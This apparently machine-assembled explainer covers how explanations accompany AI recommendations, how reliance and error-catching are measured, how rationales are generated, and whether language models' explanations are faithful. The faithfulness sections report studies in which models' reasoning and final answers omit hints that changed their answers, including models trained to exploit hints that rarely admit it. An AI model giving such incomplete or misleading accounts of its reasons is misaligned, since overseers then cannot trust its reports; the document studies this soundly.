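# Explanations shown with AI recommendations: how they are made, whether they help people catch errors, and what one sentence can convey

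## What is an explanation at decision time, and how is its effect measured?

Many AI systems, including some used by doctors, lenders and recruiters, recommend a decision in a single case and leave a person to accept or reject it. Designers often add a short text giving a reason for the recommendation, hoping it will help people decide better. Researchers have tested whether it does in many experiments, and they disagree partly because they defined "better" differently.

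In a hypothetical example, a moderator at a travel website opens a hotel review. The screen shows an AI recommendation above the review, "Remove as fake", with a one-sentence explanation below the recommendation: "The review praises the hotel in general terms and mentions no detail of the stay." The moderator can press Accept or Reject. They can accept at once, read the review first, or search it for the details that are supposedly missing.

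The person at such a screen is the operator. The sentence is a local explanation, a statement of why the AI made its recommendation in this one case. It is also a one-sentence rationale, because it gives a single reason in one sentence. Local explanations can take other forms. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) gave participants nearly the same screen, with a hotel review, the AI's verdict, and words highlighted according to how strongly each had pushed the model towards or away from that verdict. A global explanation describes the model as a whole, for example by listing the words that count most towards "fake" across thousands of reviews. That list might help a manager decide whether to buy the system, but the moderator would still have to work out which parts of it matter for the review on the screen.

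People add explanations to recommendations for different reasons, and a sentence that serves one purpose well can serve another badly. If the aim is to let the operator check a particular case, the sentence about missing details works well because anyone can compare it with the review in a few seconds. It has verifiability, which means it lets a person check the recommendation with less effort than redoing the task. If the aim is to teach the operator the AI's habits, so that a moderator learns over a few weeks that the system flags short, cheerful reviews too readily, the explanation needs faithfulness, the degree to which it reports what actually produced the recommendation. A made-up reason would teach the wrong habits, even if it fit the case. Sometimes the aim is only acceptance. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of financial advisers who want to sell the products that bring them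 the highest bonus. Such advisers don't benefit from helping clients tell good advice from bad, so their explanations only need plausibility, the degree to which an explanation sounds convincing.

How much people can gain from checking an AI's recommendations depends on the kind of mistakes it makes. Some errors follow a pattern that a person could spot or learn, while others are random and can't be detected from the case. Schemmer and colleagues argue that if all errors were random, the best policy would be to always follow an AI that is better than you on average and never follow one that is worse. Explanations of single cases can help only when some of the errors are detectable.

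Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that a perfectly rational decision-maker who can already see the case and the recommendation gains nothing from an explanation computed from those two things alone. An explanation that drew on facts missing from the screen could help. Otherwise, any benefit has to come from how the text affects an ordinary person with limited time and attention. It might direct them to the line worth reading, or it might equally lead them to stop reading.

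### Outcomes, trust and reliance

Each recommendation is right or wrong, and the operator accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) call them correct adherence, wrong adherence, correct overriding and wrong overriding. The two failures, wrong adherence and wrong overriding, are more commonly called overreliance and underreliance.

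| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is right** | Correct decision | Underreliance |
| **Recommendation is wrong** | Overreliance | Error caught |

Two rates summarise the table. Agreement with correct advice is the share of correct recommendations that the operator accepts. Error recovery is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator rejects and replaces with the right answer. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question leaves only the right one, but when there are more than two possible answers, the operator can still be wrong. For example, a doctor can reject a wrong diagnosis and replace it with another wrong one.

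All of this concerns reliance, which is behaviour. Trust is what the operator believes, or reports on a questionnaire, about how dependable the AI is. Schemmer and colleagues measured it by asking how far participants agreed, on a seven-point scale, with statements such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy." Someone may distrust a bank's adviser and still follow the advice because it seems the best option available. Schoeffer and colleagues regard trust as neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

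Calibration is the match between how far a person trusts or relies on the AI and how often it is right. Someone who expects an AI with 80% accuracy to be right four times in five has well-calibrated trust, but can still make poor decisions. If this person accepts 80 out of 100 recommendations, picked at random, they accept 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones, and catch the other 4 errors. They finish with 68 correct decisions, 12 fewer than if they had accepted everything.

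How often people follow an AI's recommendations does not determine how good their decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an extreme example in which an AI is right two thirds of the time and people follow it two thirds of the time. Final accuracy is 100% if they reject only wrong recommendations, but 33.3% if they reject only right ones. An experimenter who reports only that explanations raised reliance has not shown whether decisions improved.

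### Who would have got it right anyway?

Measuring reliance by agreement with correct advice also has a weakness, because it includes cases the AI did not influence. If the moderator decides the review is fake and then sees that the AI agrees, her acceptance still counts as good reliance. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people for an answer before they see the advice and again afterwards. They exclude every case in which the first answer matched the advice and calculate two ratios from the rest.

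- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person started out wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person started out right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

They call the pair the appropriateness of reliance. A score of 1 on both would mean perfect discrimination, which they don't expect anyone to reach in practice.

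Schemmer and colleagues tested the measure on 199 people, each of whom judged 16 hotel reviews. The model was 86% accurate, but the researchers picked the reviews so that it was right on exactly half of them. One group saw only the AI's verdict, and the other also saw highlighted words. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without the highlighting and 38.9% with it, a difference right at the usual threshold of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance barely changed, from 71.9% to 69.5%. The researchers conclude that the explanations reduced underreliance, and that people were not simply following the AI more often regardless of whether it was right.

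Without explanations, people hardly distinguished right advice from wrong. They switched to wrong advice in 28.1% of cases, keeping their right answer in the other 71.9%, and switched to right advice in 29.6%. Mostly they stuck with their first answer. With highlighting, the switching rates were 30.5% and 38.9%, so people distinguished right from wrong advice somewhat better, but accuracy after the advice was not significantly different from accuracy before it in either group. Reported trust was practically the same in both groups (4.45 and 4.40 out of 7), even though behaviour differed.

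Sticking with one's first answer seems common. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, from diagnosing skin cancer to detecting faked videos. People adopted right advice that contradicted their own answer in 34% of cases, and kept a right answer in 80% of cases where wrong advice contradicted it. These figures cover only disagreements, about a third of all cases, so they aren't comparable with an overall acceptance rate. An operator can accept most of what the AI recommends and still rarely change their answer when the two disagree.

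Schoeffer and colleagues prefer showing people the case and the advice together to using the two-step procedure, partly because many real decisions work that way and partly because people who answer first may anchor on that answer. Still, in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that scored appropriate reliance by behaviour and found that 20 used a first unaided answer in at least one condition.

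Researchers score identical behaviour differently across the 22 experiments in the same review. Ten experiments classify every final decision as in the table above, ten use Schemmer's ratios, and two use a scheme based on whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. If a person starts out wrong, gets wrong advice and ends up wrong, the four-outcome count treats this as overreliance. Schemmer's ratios exclude the case because the AI only confirmed a mistake the person had already made. Both choices are reasonable, but "overreliance" may mean different things in different papers.

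### Sensitivity and criterion

An operator may catch fewer errors because they have become harder to see or because she has become less willing to object. Signal detection theory, an old tool from psychology, separates these two causes. For example, a sentry who is more willing to challenge shadows in wartime stops more intruders and more harmless passers-by, though his eyesight has not changed. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed the theory as a framework for human oversight of AI, with the AI's errors as the signal to detect.

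The model behind it is simple. Each recommendation leaves the operator with some impression of how faulty it is. Impressions of right recommendations scatter around a low average and impressions of wrong ones around a higher average, both with the same bell-shaped spread. The operator rejects a recommendation whenever the impression passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Let H be the share of wrong recommendations that the operator rejects, and F the share of right recommendations that she rejects. Then:

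d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. An operator who rejects right and wrong recommendations at the same rate has a d′ of zero, however many errors she catches. A high c means she needs a lot of evidence of a fault before she rejects a recommendation.

If explanations help people tell right recommendations from wrong ones, d′ should rise. If they only make people accept more of both, c should rise and d′ should stay the same. A rise in c doesn't show why the operator accepts more. She may now demand stronger evidence before rejecting a recommendation, or every recommendation may look a bit sounder to her with a reason attached, and the formulas give the same result in both cases.

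Small experiments need a further adjustment. Someone who sees four wrong recommendations and rejects all four has an H of 1, and z(1) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same two formulas to score how well people check AI work, recommends adding one half to each count of rejections and one to each total. Four out of four then becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 0.9. The paper also explains that F is needed because a person who objects to everything would get full marks on a test that scores only caught errors.

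The sign of c depends on what the researcher calls a hit, and papers differ. Berger and colleagues count following right advice as a hit. Their d′ comes out the same as under the formulas above, but their c has the opposite sign, so a negative value means a tendency to accept. (When they compared advice with and without explanations, they found no clear overall pattern in either number.)

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, apply the formulas to the task itself. Their 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, and a hit was finding a theme that was there. People who got an AI recommendation with an explanation and uncertainty cues called a theme present on less evidence than people who worked alone, with c lower by 0.34. With only a recommendation, c was lower by 0.19. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups.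 This is good evidence that a display can shift the threshold without a significant change in accuracy. It doesn't directly measure overreliance, because the threshold is for reporting a theme, and the AI sometimes missed themes and sometimes reported ones that weren't there.

### A worked example with 100 recommendations

In this invented example, an AI makes 100 recommendations on yes-or-no questions, and 80 are right. Without explanations, the operator accepts 64 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones. With explanations, she accepts 72 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones. The last column shows results for a different explanation, which helps her spot errors but doesn't change how she treats right recommendations.

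| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Revealing explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 64 | 72 | 64 |
| Errors caught (of 20) | 8 | 5 | 12 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 72 | 77 | 76 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.59 | 0.61 | 1.09 |
| Criterion, c | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Accuracy with an AI that is right half the time | 60% | 57.5% | 70% |

With the persuasive explanation, the operator makes 77 correct decisions instead of 72, but she catches 5 errors instead of 8. Measuring only accuracy would make this look like a success. H falls from 0.40 to 0.25 and F from 0.20 to 0.10, so sensitivity hardly changes, while the criterion rises from 0.55 to 0.98. She has become no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. She accepts more of both, which raises her accuracy because most recommendations are right.

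If the operator's rates stay fixed, the same explanation lowers her overall accuracy when the AI is right less than 60% of the time. The explanation raises her accuracy by 10 percentage points on right recommendations and lowers it by 15 on wrong ones, so the effects cancel out when right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by three to two. With an AI that is right half the time, her accuracy falls from 60% to 57.5%. Real people may not keep their rates fixed. Schoeffer and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people relied too much on highly accurate automation and too little on weaker systems. Still, the calculation is a reason to check how often the AI was right in any experiment before interpreting a change in accuracy.

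The revealing explanation nearly doubles d′, but it yields one fewer correct decision than the persuasive one when the AI is 80% accurate. If the operator is there to catch mistakes, anyone who chose between the two designs by overall accuracy would choose the wrong one.

How much that matters depends on what mistakes cost. The persuasive explanation saves 8 needless rejections and lets through 3 more errors. Once an accepted error costs more than about 2.7 times as much as a needless rejection, it does net harm. Peh and colleagues give the general rule for where the threshold ought to be. Leaving aside any reward for correct decisions, it comes to this: the operator should reject when her impression is β times as likely to come from a wrong recommendation as from a right one, with

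β = (share right ÷ share wrong) × (cost of a needless rejection ÷ cost of a missed error).

With 80 right recommendations, 20 wrong ones and both kinds of error equally bad, β is 4. An operator with a d′ of 0.6 almost never sees evidence strong enough to meet that threshold. Her best policy is to reject fewer than one recommendation in a hundred, which gives her about 80.1 correct decisions, compared with 80 if nobody checks the AI. At that sensitivity, even the best threshold adds almost nothing to accuracy. If a missed error is four times as bad as a needless rejection, β is 1 and the best value of c is zero, so the persuasive explanation has moved her further from the best threshold.

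The example also shows why the definition of overreliance is disputed. Judged case by case, the operator with the persuasive explanation overrelied on the AI, because she accepted 15 wrong recommendations. But she scored 77, and accepting every recommendation would have scored 80, so she also seems to have relied on it too little. Guo and colleagues find the same contradiction in published experiments. They attribute it to the usual definition, which counts following wrong advice as a mistake even when following it was the better choice given what was known at the time. Their alternative starts from an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the human's own answer and the AI's answer, and always chooses whichever answer is more likely to be right. They then calculate how well this decision-maker would score if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the participants did. The difference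 between the ideal decision-maker's two scores is the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely. The difference between the constrained score and the participants' actual score is the loss from following it in the wrong cases.

This approach is similar to separating c from d′, but has the advantage of using units of payoff, so a large deviation in reliance counts for almost nothing if it barely reduces the payoff. The analyst needs each person's unaided answer and a model of what a rational person could have inferred from each case, and many experiments provide neither. Here, overreliance means accepting a wrong recommendation, whether or not accepting it was a sensible bet.

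### Why preference, trust and proxy tasks can mislead

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, found some early evidence against the shortcut of asking people which explanation they find most useful. They also tested a second shortcut, the proxy task, in which participants predict what the AI will do instead of making a decision with its help.

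Both of their online experiments used photographs of 24 plates of food and a simulated AI that judged, with 75% accuracy, whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on the plate. One kind of explanation showed four photographs of plates that the AI treated as similar. The other listed the main ingredients it had recognised, under the heading "Here are ingredients the AI recognized as main nutrients", and then said whether they reached the fat threshold. Both kinds could expose a mistake. For example, a glance at the similar plates was enough to see that the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

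In the proxy task, 183 people learned the true fat content of each plate and predicted the AI's answer. They were correct 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. Most trusted the AI more when it showed example photographs (58%), and most preferred to use that version (62%).

In the real task, another 102 people had to judge the fat content themselves. Eighteen worked alone and got 46% right. Nineteen saw recommendations without explanations and got 68% right. The remaining 65 saw recommendations with explanations, of one kind in the first half and the other kind in the second, and got 74% right. This time the preference was reversed, and 65% trusted the AI more with the ingredient lists, 68% found it more helpful, and 63% preferred it overall. But when the recommendation was wrong, people were right 63% of the time with the example photographs and only 48% of the time with the ingredient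 lists. When the recommendation was right, their accuracy was similar, at 78% with the photographs and 81% with the lists.

So people preferred the lists, even though they caught fewer errors with them. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation, but the estimates of d′ and c do differ. With the photographs and the lists respectively, d′ is about 1.10 and 0.83, and c is about 0.22 and 0.46. These values are rough because they are calculated from group averages rather than each person's own rates. They suggest that the lists made people less able to see errors and less willing to object.

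The experiment was small and used one everyday topic with a simulated AI, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with an almost identical set-up, and the main results held. The experiment shows that ratings and performance can point in opposite directions, though not how often they do. That is enough to rule out using ratings as a substitute for measuring performance.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the tasks differ in how much effort people put into the explanations. People have to study an explanation to predict the AI's answer from it, but they can glance at it or ignore it if they only want to get the plate right. An in-person follow-up is consistent with this. Eleven people did the real task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the example photographs, as participants in the proxy task had. Talking through each decision had apparently made them pay closer attention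 to the explanations than they would have in silence. The same problem may affect the two-step procedure behind Schemmer's ratios, because people who have just committed to an answer may read the AI's reasons more critically than people who see them together with the case.

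## How are the sentences made, and do they report the AI's real reasons?

An operator can learn the AI's reasons from an explanation only if those reasons shaped the text. Designers can produce a one-sentence rationale in at least four ways: fill in a template from numbers that describe the model, train a text generator on explanations that people gave, ask a language model to justify the answer afterwards, or shorten the reasoning a model wrote out on its way to the answer.

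In a hypothetical case, a customs system gives each shipment a score between 0 and 1 and recommends holding any that scores above 0.50. The average score is 0.20. One shipment scores 0.55, and three details account for the difference from the average: the sender is new (+0.31), the weight doesn't match the declaration (+0.22), and the importer has a long payment history (−0.18). Depending on the method used to explain the score, the operator might see any of the following sentences.

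| Method | Sentence | New sender (+0.31) | Weight mismatch (+0.22) | Payment history (−0.18) | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | "Held because the sender is new." | Kept | Dropped | Dropped | Nothing |
| Generator trained on inspectors' explanations | "I held it because the weight was off, so someone may have repacked it." | Dropped | Kept | Dropped | Repacking |
| Language model asked afterwards | "Held because a new sender and a wrong weight together suggest smuggling." | Kept | Kept | Dropped | Smuggling |
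| Shortened reasoning text | "Held because the new sender and wrong weight outweigh the importer's payment history." | Kept | Kept | Kept | Nothing |

All four leave out the numbers, so the operator can't see that the score was only just above the threshold.

### Filling a template from feature contributions

A template needs contributions to work from, and most modern models are too complex for anyone to read them off directly. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a way to estimate them from outside, called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME makes many copies of the case with some details blanked out, records the model's score for each copy, and fits a simple formula to the scores. The explanation of a case x is

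ξ(x) = argmin L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where "argmin" means choosing the g that makes the total as small as possible.

- f is the model that needs explaining. It turns a case into a score.
- g is a candidate explanation from a family of simple models, usually a sum with one number for each detail.
- π measures how close a copy is to the original case, so that close copies count for more.
- L(f, g, π) is the misfit. For each copy, LIME squares the gap between the model's score and the formula's score, multiplies it by π, and adds up the results.
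- Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set a maximum number of details and rule out any formula that uses more.

Suppose in the customs model a new sender alone adds 0.25, a weight mismatch alone adds 0.16, the combination adds a further 0.12, and the payment history always subtracts 0.18. Keeping or blanking out each of the three details gives eight possible copies. If each blanked-out detail halves how much a copy counts, the best-fitting formula assigns +0.33 to the new sender, +0.24 to the weight mismatch and −0.18 to the payment history. These contributions differ from the figures in the table, and together with the formula's starting value they add up to 0.54 instead of 0.55.

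The figures in the table come from SHAP, a method that Lundberg and Lee proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP starts from the average score, reveals the details one at a time, and records how much each one moves the expected score. If the sender comes first, it adds 0.25 and the weight then adds 0.28. If the weight comes first, it adds 0.16 and the sender then adds 0.37. Averaging over the possible orders gives 0.31 for the sender and 0.22 for the weight.

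This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Lundberg and Lee proved that these are the only additive contributions with all three of these properties: they add up exactly to the score, a missing detail gets zero, and a detail's contribution never shrinks when the model changes to make that detail matter more. With its usual settings, LIME violates the first property, the third, or both.

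*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that, despite the proof, analysts must still choose a value function, which defines the model's score when some details are hidden. In the customs case, they could fill in a hidden sender from all past shipments or only from those of similar weight, and this choice could change the contributions. LIME's results can also vary because it normally samples its copies at random, as *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows. Reporting contributions to two decimal places can therefore suggest more certainty than either method provides.

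A short program then picks the largest contribution that favours the recommendation and inserts it after "Held because". The resulting sentence in the table is true, but an operator could easily misread it to mean that the system holds everything from new senders. In fact, a shipment with a new sender and nothing else unusual would score 0.45 and go through.

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) object to ever explaining a model with a simpler stand-in. They argue that a completely faithful stand-in would make the original model understandable and leave nothing to explain, so any useful stand-in is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. That is a good argument against treating a stand-in as a full description. But analysts can measure how well a stand-in matches the model near a particular case, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users that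 estimate. Ribeiro and colleagues also concede that if the model behaves irregularly even near the case, there may be no simple sum that fits.

### Training a generator on human explanations

In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) taught a neural network to explain game moves as a person would. The game was Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a road and then a river. An earlier stage of the project, described in *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), had used a rule-based grammar to produce the rationales. For the 2019 study, 60 people played the game, which paused for ten seconds after each move so that they could say why they had made it. Software transcribed their answers, and the players could correct the text. The network learned from more than 2,000 of these examples to turn a description of the board and a move into a sentence, much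 as a translation program turns one language into another.

Ehsan and colleagues built two versions. One received only the seven-by-seven block of squares around the frog and produced concise reasons, such as "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log." The other received the whole board and produced fuller reasons that often mentioned what might happen next. When 65 people compared them, they preferred the fuller version by 48 to 15 on confidence in the agent's ability, by 46 to 17 for a robot that had just made a mistake, and by 45 to 18 for one that had done something unexpected.

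This doesn't show that longer sentences are better in general, because the longer ones also drew on more of the board and sounded more like planning. Some participants liked the concise ones because they were easier to follow. Participants didn't have to judge whether a move was good, so the study measured their preferences, not whether the sentences helped them catch errors.

It also measured plausibility, not faithfulness. In a separate study, 128 people rated the generated sentences higher than explanations picked at random from the collection but lower than the best human ones. Ehsan and colleagues write that their rationales "do not necessarily reveal the true decision making process". The moves in the videos used in these studies came from human players, so there was no AI decision to reveal.

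A generator trained on customs inspectors' explanations would have the same limitation. It might produce a sentence about the weight because inspectors often mention it, even when the sender affected the score more. The sentence would be faithful only as far as the inspectors' reasons happened to match the factors that determined the score.

### Asking a language model afterwards

A language model writes one piece of text at a time, each based on the text before it. If someone asks why it recommended holding the shipment, the text before it contains the case file and the answer, but no record of the computation that connected them. The same network produces the answer and the explanation, so the two may share causes. But the model can also write what any informed reader of the file might find convincing, such as a theory about smuggling. (Where a system logs its actions, designers can build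 statements from the log instead.)

Asking a model for an explanation can also change how accurately it predicts, according to evidence cited in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026). A tester who asks for reasons may therefore be studying a different decision from the one the model would otherwise have made.

The customs file is essentially a row in a table, and language models are poor at explaining how they handle tables. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026), researchers asked a model what rule it was following and drew the dividing line that the rule implied. The stated rule did not match the data in 14 of 20 tasks. The model's explanations often did not match its predictions, and the researchers advise against taking such explanations at face value.

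### Shortening the reasoning text

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Operators rarely have time to read it all, so a designer may show a summary. *Conscious Data Contribution via Community-Driven Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2025), which is about using reasoning texts to train other models, includes a prompt that tells a model to rewrite the reasoning as "a concise, high-level rationale" of at most 280 characters.

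Suppose the AI's reasoning about the shipment mentions the new sender, then the weight, then the payment history as a reason to release it, and ends with a decision to hold it. A good summary can fit all of that into one sentence. Keeping only the first sentence of the reasoning would leave just the sender, because it came first. Neither method can recover an influence that the reasoning text never mentioned.

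### Faithful or only plausible?

An explanation can be faithful to a model's reasoning and still be implausible. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell texts about Christianity from texts about atheism, and it was 94% accurate on texts it hadn't seen. The explanation method LIME showed that in one case the model relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those texts were in the atheism group. Because these words have little to do with religion, the explanation revealed that the model had learned the wrong thing, which a more plausible explanation might have hidden.

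The inspector-style sentence about the shipment has the opposite fault. It is plausible, but it omits the main influence on the score and adds a suspicion that played no part. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls the omission incompleteness and the addition unsoundness. The template's sentence is incomplete but sound. The inspector can still check the suspicion by weighing the parcel, and for a single decision the chance to check may matter more than faithfulness.

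*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* proposes changing the decision to fit the explanation, by removing the influence of anything the explanation left out. This made explanations more faithful on two datasets. Applied to the template's sentence, the same idea would leave the new sender as the only reason. The score would fall to 0.45, and the system would release the shipment. No single reason fully explains the original decision, because none was enough to produce it.

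### Do models mention what moved their answers?

Researchers usually test faithfulness by introducing something to influence the model's answer and checking whether its explanation mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added cues to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues systematically shifted the models' answers, but the models' step-by-step explanations didn't mention them.

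Chen and colleagues extended the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions from two academic benchmarks and examined the cases where the hint influenced the answer. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. A similar test in customs would add "The depot manager thinks this should be held" to a file that the model would otherwise release, then check whether the model changes its recommendation without mentioning the manager.

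Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights. Each answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. An AI judge found that the reasoning text acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models didn't consistently acknowledge hints more often. The type of hint mattered more: models acknowledged 79.4% of hints that came from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% of those from a Stanford professor, and 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer.

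DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly double its earlier result, but this does not clearly show an improvement since 2025. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model itself may have changed. The scoring method alone can change the results substantially. A second method, which started with a keyword search, put acknowledgement of the professor hint at 97.3% instead of 53.9%. A text can mention the professor without stating that the professor's opinion determined the answer.

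Young also compared the models' reasoning texts with their final answers, which matters more for an operator who sees only a short final text. A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation may be that the prompt told them to "select exactly one answer", and a bare answer has no room for reasons. Either way, someone who read only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

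Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that this kind of test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A verbal account has to compress what happens inside a large network, so it may omit a hint and still describe the rest correctly. They ran the standard test on three small models, and it labelled at least 80% of the reasoning texts unfaithful. When they replaced those texts with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, which suggests that the reasoning had helped produce the answer even though it didn't mention the hint.

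They also generated many explanations for each question, reasoning that if an explanation left out the hint only because it was incomplete, other attempts should sometimes include it. With 16 attempts, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once, while the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts hardly helped with hints in the form of metadata or visual marks. Incompleteness therefore explains some of the omissions, but not all of them. Even when it is the cause, an operator sees only one explanation and may not learn about the hint.

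### Partly faithful, and open to training

An explanation that omits something can still be informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how far explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next. They took cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, and recorded the answers and explanations of 18 models. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case in which at most two details differed, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

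gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is 30% (6 of the 20 percentage points left to gain). The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations improved predictions.

To test whether the models were drawing on knowledge of themselves, Mayne and colleagues replaced their explanations with ones from other models that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and in the other families the drop was even smaller. The drop is evidence of some self-knowledge, but most of the benefit came from information that another capable model could have supplied.

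Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next case wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, although an operator who had learned the stated principle would have predicted that it would let the car continue.

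The predictors in this study were language models, and people may use explanations differently. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a similar test with both human users and model judges, and Mayne and colleagues describe the results as positive.

Researchers can also give a model known reasons for its choices and ask it to report them. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each with random preferences about five attributes. Macbeth, for example, might care a lot about ceiling height when buying a flat. The training examples showed only the choices, not the preferences behind them. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The correlation between the reported weights and those the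 models actually used was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Versions without this training scored close to zero, so the models weren't just guessing from common sense.

Further training on correct reports raised the correlations to about 0.75, even for characters whose reports weren't in that training. The models also became better at reporting preferences that the researchers had not instilled. A customs model with this ability could give rough estimates of how much the sender, the shipment's weight and the payment history each affected its recommendation. But Plunkett and colleagues asked for numbers on a fixed list of attributes, and models may report less when unprompted.

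There is also some evidence that a model is the best candidate to explain itself. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that training a model to describe its own internal workings generally worked better than training a different model, even a much more capable one, to describe them.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, tried to train models to volunteer the reasons that had affected their answers. They inserted a word or a biased hint into a question and checked whether the answer changed. For example, adding "secretly" to a story about someone staying late to finish a colleague's report might change the model's view of the motive from helpfulness to taking credit. They rewarded the model for mentioning the insertion when it had changed the answer and for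 leaving it out when it had not, so that the model could not score well by mentioning everything.

In two small models, the correlation between what changed the answer and what the explanation mentioned rose from near zero to as much as 0.66, and it reached 0.69 on a dataset not used in training. When the models were taught only to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer, they learned to detect the influence but still left it out of their explanations.

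Training on one kind of influence mostly didn't carry over to the other. Before training, Cheah and colleagues determined which insertions mattered, and they didn't update those labels afterwards, so part of the gain may come from the models' decisions drifting towards the labels. The trained models wrote shorter explanations, especially when they mentioned no influence. Shorter explanations reduced the risk of naming a false influence, but Cheah and colleagues warn that they may leave out context a human overseer needs.

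## Do explanations help people notice when the AI is wrong?

An explanation can report the AI's real reasons and still not help if the operator keeps accepting the same wrong recommendations. By 2020, several experiments had found that people who saw explained recommendations were more accurate than people who worked alone. This seemed to show that explanations helped, but the AI was accurate enough that people could have gained simply by agreeing with it more often. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that in these experiments the AI was more accurate by itself than with the person. For example, when Lai and colleagues tested people on fake hotel reviews, they were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI, while the AI by itself was right 87.0% of the time.

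### When the AI is no better than the person

Bansal and colleagues therefore matched the AI's accuracy to that of ordinary people. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: deciding whether a beer review was positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Those who passed a short screening judged 50 reviews or answered 20 questions. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. After each answer, people learned whether they were right. For the reviews, they earned an extra bonus for scoring above 90%, which they couldn't do just by following the AI.

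In each task, about 100 people worked alone, and about 100 saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. The remaining groups, also of about 100 people each, saw an explanation as well. For reviews, the simplest explanation highlighted the words that contributed most to the recommended answer, as estimated by LIME. For the LSAT, it was an argument of at most two sentences for the recommended answer, which the researchers had condensed from a preparation book or written themselves.

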